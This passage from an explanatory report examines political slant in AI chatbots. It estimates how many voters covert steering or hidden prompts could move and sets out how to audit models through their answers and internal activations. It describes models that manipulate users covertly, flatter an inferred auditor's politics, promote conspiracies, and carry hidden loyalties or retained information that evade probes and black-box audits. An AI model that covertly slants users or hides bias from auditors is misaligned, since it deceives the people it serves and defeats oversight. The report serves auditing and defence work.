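For the share of the effect that persists, the table uses one-third after a month, which Vanguard reports for the United States, and 14% after a median of ten months, which Hackenburg and colleagues found.

| Scenario, per million users | People moved at first | After one month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert slant reaches everyone (1 point) | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
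| 1.2% have an open conversation (21 points) | 2,500 | 840 | 350 |
| 8% have an open conversation (21 points) | 16,800 | 5,600 | 2,400 |
| Everyone has an open conversation (21 points) | 210,000 | 70,000 | 29,000 |

The largest total is 600 times the smallest. Covert slant and open persuasion move the same number of people when about 5% of users (1 in 21) agree to the open conversation. If fewer agree, covert slant moves more people despite its weaker effect on each person, because it doesn't need anyone's consent.

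Given the rough margin of error above, the covert row's 10,000 could be anything from zero to about 35,000. The persistence figures come from open conversations, and covert effects may fade faster or slower. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, whereas a partisan operator would push everyone the same way. If half the users already agreed with the operator, the 10,000 would drop to about 5,000.

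Audience size matters as much as any of this. In surveys, 8% to 40% of American adults say they have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked. That is about 22 to 108 million people, so a one-point shift in opinion among them would move between 220,000 and 1.1 million, but only if they all used the same slanted model. A company with 50,000 users, running its own version of an open-weight model, would move about 500 people at first, and the effect would shrink to about 70 people after ten months.

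These totals don't measure the harm from publishing a vector. Where a hidden prompt would have the same effect, the harm from publishing includes only the people whose opinions shift during any extra time the vector goes undetected. That extra time could matter, because users noticed Grok's new prompt within days, while the covert effect in the table took eight weeks to reach one point.

### Votes, and what people know

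Someone can change her mind about a tariff and still vote for the same party, or not vote at all. Average shifts on a scale are especially easy to misread, because a voter whose liking for a candidate rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for the other candidate.

The election experiments also asked participants whom they would vote for. About one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, switched their stated choice of candidate. David Rand, a senior author, warned in an interview published by Vanguard that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that AI messages raised support for candidates who shared the messages' views, but they too measured stated support. People may change their minds again during weeks of campaigning, as they hear the other side's arguments, or may not make the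 effort to vote.

Real elections reveal little about how far AI moves opinions, because nobody can rerun them without the AI. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, which Democrats won easily. The advertisements may still have moved some votes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not produced real-world persuasion. That should lower estimates of the effect of covert slant, although successful covert influence would be hard to detect by design.

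Slanted answers can leave people misinformed even when no vote changes. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models instructed to argue for the theory raised belief in it substantially, just as models arguing against it lowered belief. A later correction reversed the increase, but someone has to notice a falsehood before they can correct it. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had made things up. Invented quotations like those in Tam's steered answers could therefore mislead readers who never change their position on Medicare.

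### Whether steered text has the same effect

Researchers have measured how text from a steered model affects people, but not how it affects their political views. The largest such study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), trained a vector that made Llama 3.1 70B colder or more eager for a relationship with the user. It randomly assigned 3,534 British adults to different steering strengths, and most of them talked to the model every weekday for four weeks.

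The warmer versions made people more attached to the model. After four weeks, they raised the belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points compared with the colder versions, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. So steering can change people's beliefs, and repetition can matter. In a separate test with 297 people, the text did not become significantly less coherent at any steering strength the researchers used, so undetected steering is more plausible in a model of this size than the garbled essays from 7-billion-parameter models might suggest.

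Some of the participants spent the month discussing British policy, but the vector changed the model's manner, not its politics, and the reported outcomes don't include political opinions. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) provides even less direct evidence. Its 190 participants rated the emotional tone of steered text, which shows that readers perceive the change but not whether it affects their opinions.

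No published experiment appears to have measured people's political views after they used a politically steered model. The effect is inferred from the findings that steering slants text and that slanted text produced by hidden prompts moves people's opinions. The second finding may not fully apply to steering, because Fisher and colleagues' instructions named a side on every topic, while steering gives a broad tilt that varies from one answer to the next. Steered text could therefore be less convincing even at the same average slant.

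Researchers could test this by repeating the budget task with a steered model, a prompted model and an unmodified one. They would first adjust the steered and prompted models until blind raters scored their answers as equally slanted. If those two models then moved people's budgets equally far, teams could estimate the effect of a new steering vector from ratings of the text it produces, without exposing more people to hidden slant.

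## Auditing a model's answers for slant

An output audit uses only a model's answers, so anyone who can use a chatbot can run one. The auditor decides what would count as slant, writes prompts that could reveal it, varies who seems to be asking, and scores the answers. Repeating the test shows how much the score varies by chance.

An audit starts with a definition of slant, because the definition can decide the result. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B two tests of whether it treats the left and the right alike. The model scored 82% on one and 21% on the other. Other audits instead check whether a model's survey answers resemble those of one party's voters, or whether single answers contain loaded language.

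### What a questionnaire measures

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and collected 30,990 responses. The questionnaires were the Political Compass Test, 1,540 survey questions from the Pew Research Center (an American polling organisation), and a 25-question quiz that sorts Americans into political types. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

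On the Political Compass Test, a tendency to agree pushes a model's score to the right. By Törnberg and Schimmel's count, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of the 62 items and the left-wing answer to 20. The other six, including one about astrology, have no clear politics. Törnberg and Schimmel scored each answer from −2 (left) to 2 (right), with mild agreement worth one point in the item's direction. A model with no political views that mildly agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or about 0.26 to the right. This effect can't explain the models' left lean and may hide some of it.

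The Pew questions are useful because thousands of Democrats and Republicans have answered them. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far a model's answer was from each party's answers by counting how many answers would have to move, and by how many steps, for the two to match. Suppose a question has three options in order. Half of Democrats pick the first and half the second, while all Republicans pick the third. A model that picks the first is half a step from the Democrats on average and two steps from the Republicans. Dividing by the largest possible distance, two steps, gives 0.25 and 1, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

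The models were closer to Democrats 57% to 63% of the time on all 1,540 questions, and 75% to 82% of the time on the 293 that divide the parties most. An auditor can therefore report a mild or a strong lean in the same model by choosing different questions. The voters' answers date from 2017 to 2021, and party opinion may have moved since.

### Changing who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before each of the 500 Pew questions with the largest gap between the parties, leaving the questions and answer options unchanged. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

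| Who seems to be asking | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (default) | 70% to 77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the default |
| A progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and put all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass Test, while GPT-4o only moved towards it, from −1.12 to −0.50. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the shift, which persisted over 36,000 further calls and was about five times the typical variation between repeated answers.

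Törnberg and Schimmel report that the rightward shift was eight times as large as the leftward one, but this ratio is unstable because it divides a move of 0.081 towards Republicans by a move of 0.010 towards Democrats, which is close to zero. When the shifts are measured in shares of questions, the ratio is about three. Another of their analyses gives 13, and averaging four runs gives no leftward shift, so no ratio can be calculated. It is safer to say that the conservative sentence had a much larger effect.

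### Whether models cater to the auditor

They suggest the difference arises because models take a bare survey question to come from an academic who wants a liberal answer. Models would then already be giving that answer, so learning that the asker is progressive would change little. In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic option 75% of the time by default, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

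A ceiling effect could explain much of the difference without any guess about the asker. A model that is already closer to Democrats on about 74% of questions can rise by at most 26 points but can fall by 74. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive sentence produced about 58% of the largest possible shift in its direction, and the conservative sentence about 61%. The distance measure has a similar limit. In the three-option example, no single answer can be closer than 0.25 to the Democrats, because Democrats disagree among themselves.

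Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling is a natural explanation, and use it to argue against the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for the progressive (−0.79). Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, though, which with six models requires a size above 0.81. The pattern would also appear if the sentence brought every model to about the same place, since those that started further left would have further to go. It doesn't explain why the models moved. Some may have read the sentence as a request to answer like a conservative, which Törnberg and Schimmel think is only a partial explanation.

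Other results in the paper weaken the claim that the default lean is mostly a response to an imagined liberal academic. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but the models placed this person at 3.9 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, almost exactly in the middle. When the asker was a retiree filling in a survey from the mail, answers moved right by only 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. This result isn't conclusive, because a model may still assume a pollster is involved when a retiree asks survey questions. Also, a model asked what someone wants to hear may just name the answer it would have given anyway.

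The asker's stated politics strongly affects the answers, but the cause of the model's default lean is still unsettled. An auditor should repeat the questions with a few ordinary askers and one from each party, and publish every result. Otherwise, a model's habit of agreeing with its users can look like covert slant by the provider, and vice versa.

### Scoring matched pairs

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tested models for what they call covert political bias rather than for political opinions. A model has this bias if it treats comparable topics from the left and right unequally while appearing neutral. They chose 50 pairs of topics by hand, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They then asked each model to describe or argue why each topic is good, bad, right or wrong, using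 five wordings of each request. This produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

A second model, the judge, then scored the answers in two ways. For *sentiment consistency*, it compared the two answers in a pair, checking for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side or blaming one side's failures on outside forces. For *helpfulness consistency*, it graded each answer separately on how directly and fully it did what the user asked.

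A poor model can do well on either score alone. A model that hedges on every political request treats both sides alike but is unhelpful. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, came close to this. It scored 48.6% for sentiment, higher than any newer model in the table below scored before consistency training, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that writes whatever propaganda the user requests would score well on helpfulness. Phan and colleagues say it would score badly on sentiment, because each answer would manipulate the reader in favour of the side the prompt favoured. This is less certain, because the judge looks for differences between the answers, and two equally harsh attacks might pass.

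The last column gives the models' scores on a paired test by Anthropic, which Phan and colleagues also ran.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
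| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading because the score is an average over single answers. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would get 50%, the same as one that half-helped both, so an auditor should also report the average for each side. Neither score shows the direction of a bias. A model that favoured the left on half the pairs and the right on the other half could score the same as one that always favoured the left, though only the second has a political slant in the usual sense.

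### One pair from prompt to score

Phan and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 received the same hostile question about Islam and about Christianity. It wrote a critique of Christianity under ten headings, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to political authoritarianism, and mostly blamed the religion and its institutions. It declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, instead offering a shorter critique of blasphemy laws, theocratic governments and extremist movements, and pointed out that many Muslims are liberal or secular.

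Suppose the three possible grades count as 0, 50 and 100%. A judge would probably find frequent bias in this pair and so give it 0% for sentiment consistency. It might rate the answer on Christianity helpful (100%) and the one on Islam partly helpful (50%), for an average helpfulness of 75%. A model that refused both requests would get 100% for sentiment consistency and 0% for helpfulness.

To tell whether the model favours Islam or is just careful about it, the auditor also needs its answers to the opposite request, to say how good each religion is. If GPT-5.5 praised Islam freely and hedged its praise of Christianity, the two results together would suggest a preference for Islam. If it hedged its praise of Islam too, caution about the topic would be the better explanation.

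### Training for consistency

To reduce the bias, Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a political position or figure was, and the model earned a reward for answering directly and usefully. The other half asked the model to describe a topic. For each of these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin, and the training judge rated where Qwen's answer fell between the two on a five-point scale.

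The reward for these descriptions multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so a bland answer couldn't score well. A balanced, useful answer scored 4 × 3 = 12, a balanced but noncommittal one scored 4 × 1 = 4, and a useful answer at either extreme scored 1 × 3 = 3. After training, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both the highest of any model tested.

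If the right-wing spun answer is milder than the left-wing one, the midpoint between them will be off centre, and training will pull the model off centre too. Phan and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-5.5 produced usable pairs for only 45% of topics, compared with 98% for Gemini. A model can also treat both sides equally without having centrist opinions. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale built from simulated politicians' policy preferences, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at 9.5.

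The training results suggest that a developer can reduce slant across many topics with modest drawbacks. Phan and colleagues did not test whether a hidden prompt or a steering vector would bring the slant back.

### AI judges and disputed counterparts

It is impractical to have people read thousands of long answers each time a model changes, so these tests use other models as judges. To reduce the risk of rewarding one judge's habits, Phan and colleagues trained with Gemini and evaluated with GPT-5.5, then repeated the scoring with three other judges. The trained Qwen model ranked first under all four, but its sentiment score ranged from 45.2% to 61.5%, and the order of the commercial models changed. GPT-5.5 ranked first among six commercial models when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other judges. The leading scores were close, so this may not be favouritism, but it is a good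 reason not to use a model as the judge in a comparison that includes it.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Models may agree more because they apply the instructions more carefully, or because they learned similar ideas of what sounds neutral. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one disagreement over Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed polite, neutral answers that didn't do what the user asked. A credible audit therefore also needs people from both parties to rate a sample blind.

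A harder problem is that some of the paired topics are not close counterparts. Phan and colleagues include close pairs, such as Keynes and Friedman, but they also match systemic racism with rugged individualism. People on the left use "systemic racism" for something they oppose, so a request to argue that it is good doesn't favour their side. Other loosely matched pairs are the streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. A model that treats the two topics in such a pair differently may be biased, or may be responding to real differences between them.

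Phan and colleagues' own list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, or presenting unequal arguments as equal. Consistency therefore can't be the only standard, and someone has to judge which differences are justified. To help with that judgment, the auditor could ask Democrats and Republicans to rate how comparable each pair is before they see any answers, then check whether the result changes without the pairs they dispute. All 50 pairs come from American or Western politics, so an audit for another country would need its own list.

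### Developers' own tests

Companies can cite their own evaluations under Executive Order 14319, so what these tests measure matters to buyers as well as researchers. When OpenAI published its test, it was still unclear how companies could comply with the order, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for one in favour of Republican policy. A Claude model checks whether the answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records refusals and whether each answer mentions opposing views. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude, Grok and Llama models ran with their public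 system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without any, so small differences in score mean little.

Newer Claude models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show much improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The test may also miss differences in wording, given that GPT-5.5 scored 90% on it but 38% for sentiment consistency.

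OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores answers individually instead of comparing them in pairs. The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage, language that inflames or dismisses the user's view, and unjustified refusals. The GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier ones, whose worst score was 0.138.

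Charged liberal questions produced the most bias, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found that a progressive asker changes little. Both findings could be right, because a multiple-choice answer can't go beyond the most liberal option, while an essay can always become more heated.

OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT's real answers, including those about recipes and computer code, show signs of political bias. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of political answers could show such signs. The evaluation also left out web search, which is apparently the main source of Grok's Republican lean.

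Both companies published their methods. Anthropic also released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun its test on any model. Phan and colleagues used the test to score a Claude model from outside the company.

### How certain a score is

Phan and colleagues' 1,000 pairs cover only 50 pairs of topics. Suppose the sentiment grades have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If all 1,000 grades were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points. If the 20 grades within each topic pair were perfectly correlated, the test would be only as precise as one with 50 grades, and the margin would be about 11 points. The actual margin is probably somewhere in between. Qwen's gain of 40.6 points is well above both margins, but the 2.5-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 could easily be noise. Adding topics would improve an audit's precision more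 than adding wordings of the same topics.

Scores also change from one model version to the next. The average of Phan and colleagues' two measures was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. Auditors need to name the exact version, the date and any system prompt, and repeat the audit after each update.

An audit should also test the product that people use, because a system prompt can change the results. When Phan and colleagues added the public system prompt from Anthropic's website to Claude Opus 4.7, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

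### What answers alone can reveal

An output audit works the same way whether a slant comes from a steering vector, a hidden prompt, fine-tuning or search results. If a vector makes a chatbot more favorable to one party on the topics tested, the scores can show it even when nobody knows the vector exists. As Camargo proved, an audit can't identify the cause. If the chatbot runs on an open-weight model, running the same prompts on the public original with the same settings can at least show that the provider changed something.

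A slant confined to a few topics is much easier to miss. Anthropic's test covers 150 topics, with nine pairs for each. If a provider slanted every answer on one topic and none on the others, the overall score would fall by only 0.67 points, less than the difference between two Claude versions. Publishing scores by topic makes such a slant visible, but only if the test includes that topic.

A test that covers every political topic can still miss a slant aimed at only some users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests grade single answers to short prompts, without the account history or long conversation that a provider could use to choose its targets. Audits through real accounts have a better chance of catching this kind of slant. If a provider slanted answers for 1% of users at random, a sample of 160 accounts, as in the ChatGPT election audit, would have an 80% chance of including at least one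 of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 accounts. The auditor would also have to ask each account enough questions to tell a steady slant from ordinary variation. If the provider targeted only undecided voters in one state, even a national sample of 299 accounts might include none of them.

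## Auditing a model's internal activations when slant may lie in other directions

An auditor who can read a model's activations can measure them along a published political direction. A score near zero shows only that the model has little slant along that direction, though its provider will want to present the score as proof of neutrality.

### What a single reading leaves out

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the published probe, v = (1, 0), measures only the first. The slant in the model's activations is s = (0.1, 0.9). Later layers, which turn the activation into an answer, weight both numbers equally, with w = (1, 1). The probe's reading is v·s = 0.1. The effect on the answer is w·s = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, ten times the probe's reading.

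| Pattern in the activation | Probe reading (v·s) | Effect on the answer (w·s) |
|---|---|---|
| The slant, (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The slant after ablation along v, (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 |
| A harmless pattern, (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Ablation brings the reading to exactly zero but leaves 90% of the effect in place. The last row shows the opposite error, where the probe gives a high reading but later layers cancel the pattern and the answer doesn't change.

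In general, the effect splits into two parts:

w·s = (w·v)(v·s) + w·(s − (v·s)v)

The probe can detect only the first part, which is 0.1 here. The other 0.9 comes from directions perpendicular to v. In Llama 3.1 8B, one probe reading measures only one of the 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/64, so a slant unrelated to the probe would typically register at less than 2% of its true size. A real political slant would probably overlap more than that with a probe that predicts party well, but an auditor can't assume how much more.

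A probe can miss a slant even if nobody tried to hide it. A developer who had never seen the probe could train a model on one-sided text, and the resulting change might lie mostly outside the probe's direction.

### Political shifts along other directions

Even a vector with no political label can change a model's political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with the parties' positions. In Mistral 7B, steering toward positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and steering toward negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

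Both results can be true. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 28 of 40 statements and with its rival on 16. If five answers switch from the first party's position to the second's, the model still agrees more with the first party, 23 to 21. An auditor who checked only which party the model agrees with more would miss the shift. Whether a political probe would detect it depends on how much the emotion vectors overlap with the probe's direction.

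This evidence comes from one model. Qwen 2.5 7B gave fixed answers on 89% of the statements and Gemma 2 9B on 95%, which left too little variation to measure. One vector, which set moral rules against consequences, changed Mistral's moral judgements but had no effect on either of the study's political tests.

Capturing political content itself may also require several directions. Hu and colleagues divided it into four dimensions: economic (equality against markets), diplomatic (global against national), civil (liberty against authority) and social (progress against tradition). GPT-4o wrote left- and right-leaning statements based on 970 news headlines, which the researchers used to find vectors for each dimension. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and authority, a right-wing one, had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. A single left–right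 probe in an early layer could therefore confuse the two sides.

An audit's result also depends on the method used to find the direction. In Mistral 7B, linear probes classified the statements correctly 95% of the time on average, and differences of means 89%. A third method, which takes the main axis of variation between paired statements, scored 54%, barely better than guessing. An auditor who used that method might conclude that a model has no slant only because the method failed to detect it.

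On statements from new sources, a single left–right probe lost accuracy while the four separate probes remained accurate. The test somewhat favoured the separate probes, because some of the new statements came from the political quiz that Hu and colleagues had used to define their four dimensions. But the gap between the labelling and voting results led Zhang to a similar conclusion, that ideology occupies several partly separate structures.

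### A Republican score on balanced text

Probes can also raise false alarms. *The Neutral Mask*, a June 2026 paper by Tam, compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model has only learned to continue text. The aligned model, released as "Instruct", then had alignment training, which taught it to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer.

Tam gave both versions 84 prompts on subjects ranging from abortion and the Vietnam War to cooking a steak. The scores are readings along Tam's layer-18 direction, where positive values mean Republican.

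| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest score | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The range shrank more than fourfold, and the text changed too. When the prompt began "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the foundation's own voice, while the aligned model called the foundation a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

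That prompt had the highest score, so it accounts for much of the fourfold figure. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the aligned model's. The scores do vary less in the aligned model, but it is less clear that this reflects a narrower range of partisanship, because Tam trained the probe on the aligned model and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all.

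The prompt format may also have made the aligned model's activations more alike, regardless of what alignment training had done to the model's politics. The model's answers look like replies to a user, so it probably received the prompts in a chat format, in which every prompt would have ended with the same few tokens.

The aligned model's average of 0.169 matters more to an auditor. On the same scale, Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086, so the model scored further right than the average Republican tweet. Yet Tam judged its text balanced on all 84 prompts. That judgement is Tam's own, and a matched-pair test might find subtler differences in how the model treats each side, but the printed answers look nothing like party messages.

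To see where the 0.169 comes from, Tam split it up with a sparse autoencoder:

- **0.114 (68%)** is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every activation.
- **0.041 (24%)** comes from features. About 34 of them push right by a total of 0.232 and about 30 push left by 0.191, so they nearly cancel.
- **0.013 (8%)** is error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

One feature accounts for 79% of the 0.041. It responds to formal, structured writing with numbered points and citations, and Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists as activating it most. So a model that has learned to answer in lists gets a slightly Republican score because of its formatting.

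*The Neutral Mask* attributes the much larger constant, 0.114, to the average position of the congressional tweets. That can't be right as it stands, because the average over all tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080. The constant is a value the autoencoder learned during training and need not equal any average. About two-thirds of the score therefore has no established political meaning.

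An auditor can guard against this kind of error by first running the probe on plainly neutral text in the same format as the answers, such as recipes in numbered lists. The auditor should then compare the probe's scores on political answers with that baseline, not with zero.

The feature results are also misleadingly reassuring. None of Tam's five political features was active in the aligned model on any of the 84 prompts, but the autoencoder has thousands of other features that could represent politics. The five labels are imprecise too. In the base model, the feature labelled as social justice advocacy was active on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

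### Whether alignment training cuts the link

Tam then steered both versions on 12 prompts, using two policy features, three writing-style features and the full probe direction. At the highest strength, a feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the aligned model still described what the programmes were designed to do. From results like these, *The Neutral Mask* concludes that alignment training stops partisan directions from affecting the text.

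The paper adds that the activations still respond, because steering moved the two models' partisan scores by identical amounts. But adding the same vector always changes the score by the same amount, even in a model that has learned nothing about politics.

"Severs" overstates the result. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam had already made the same aligned model praise or attack Medicare for All by amplifying the full direction. *The Neutral Mask* itself cites that success as evidence that the model's neutrality is fragile. Together, the two papers suggest that alignment training makes the model resist some kinds of steering but not others.

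The difference might be due to how strongly the model was steered or along which direction. At the top setting, the two policy features moved the partisan score by about 1.5 and 1.3, while the full direction moved it by 12. All of the paper's examples of steered text come from the policy features. Examples from the full direction would show whether the aligned model resists partisan steering in general or only weak steering.

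The format of the prompts might also explain it. The aligned model continued half-finished sentences in the first paper and replied like an assistant in the second. If the chat format triggers the balanced style, alignment training may protect people who chat with the model but not people who use it to complete text. An auditor should therefore test every format the product offers. Results from Llama 3.1 also may not carry over to newer models, because its alignment training involved no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which many current models use.

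Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap between activations and answers in Mistral 7B. At each layer, they worked out which word the model would choose if it stopped there. When they steered it to the political right on a question about taxing the rich, the top word in most of the later layers expressed a negative verdict. In the last two layers, the top word changed to "subject", the start of a reply that the question is subjective.

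An internal audit can detect a political lean that doesn't appear in the model's answers. Calling those answers slanted would be unfair, but the auditor should still report the lean, because steering or fine-tuning might bring it into the answers.

### What remains after someone removes a direction

A provider might respond to an audit by removing the political direction from its model. Research on concept erasure, which tries to delete one concept from activations while leaving the rest intact, shows why an auditor should test the edited model with new probes.

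In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts from the activations of 13 language models: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They trained a new, nonlinear probe on what was left and compared it with always guessing the most common label. After LEACE, a method that targets everything a linear probe could use, the new probe still beat guessing by about 19 percentage points on average. After INLP, which repeatedly removes the direction a linear probe finds, it beat guessing by about 14 to 16 points.

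The average combines very different results for the three concepts. Linear methods were enough for sycophancy, so gender and safety must account for nearly all of the remaining signal, or about 28 points each after LEACE. Avitan and colleagues did not test politics, and their results don't show which of the three it would resemble. Their own nonlinear method brought the margin close to zero, but they caution that this holds for one kind of probe and does not guarantee that the information is gone.

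*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as its erasure method keeps fewer dimensions. Removing a single direction is therefore unlikely to erase a concept that the model has spread over many directions.

A much smaller experiment shows that a model can retain information it no longer outputs. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature but keep reconstructing the others. The output for that feature fell almost to zero, and its AUC for detecting the feature fell to 0.505, no better than guessing. When they restored one number in the final layer to its earlier value, the AUC rose to 0.815, which shows that the network had kept the information.

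Their other attempt at recovery also made the output larger, but mostly on inputs that did *not* contain the feature (an AUC of 0.159). Anyone who tested only inputs with the feature would have thought it had worked. Auditors face the same risk if they test a political probe only on political text.

When Samanta and colleagues let the first layer change as well, restoring the one number no longer worked. The score of a linear probe on the network's internal state also fell from 0.867 to 0.511. An auditor might take that as proof that the feature was gone, but more flexible predictors still found traces of it. A network this small is a poor model of a chatbot, but its designers knew exactly what it contained. If a failed probe can mislead an auditor even there, it isn't enough to show that a language model has no political slant.

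### Checks that cover each other's gaps

Testing only a model's answers doesn't solve the problem. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that answer-only audits missed narrow hidden loyalties when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, although monitoring the training data caught them. Checks of a model's weights miss changes made in the serving stack, so Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Out, Bias In*, call for bias audits of the deployed system.

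A sound audit therefore combines checks that fail in different ways.

In the worked example, a second probe along (0, 1) would have read 0.9 and exposed the slant. In practice, multiple probes help most when auditors train them on different evidence, such as roll-call votes, tweets and statements about separate policy areas. Two probes trained on the same labels may find nearly the same direction, so the auditor should measure their overlap before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

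More probes also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent probes wrongly flags a neutral model 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag it. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, which the auditor can set using neutral text.

**Undisclosed tests.** A clean reading on a probe the provider has seen is weak evidence, because the provider's staff may have adjusted the model until that number looked good, even if they didn't intend to hide anything. The auditor can deposit a copy of the probes and prompts with a third party before the audit and keep them private while it runs. Publishing them afterwards lets others check that the auditor didn't choose tests to fit the result, but the next audit will then need new ones.

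When a probe flags possible slant along a direction, the auditor can ablate that direction and measure the slant of the answers again. In the worked example, the slant would fall only from 1.0 to 0.9, which would show that most of it comes from elsewhere. Ablation gives less clear results in real models, as Tam's uneven results show, so the auditor should also ablate random directions for comparison.

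If a company has built its chatbot on an open-weight model, the auditor can use the public original as a reference model, running the same prompts through both and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In the worked example, the difference would be the full (0.1, 0.9), and the auditor wouldn't need to guess a direction first. For a closed model, the provider could supply an earlier version for comparison.

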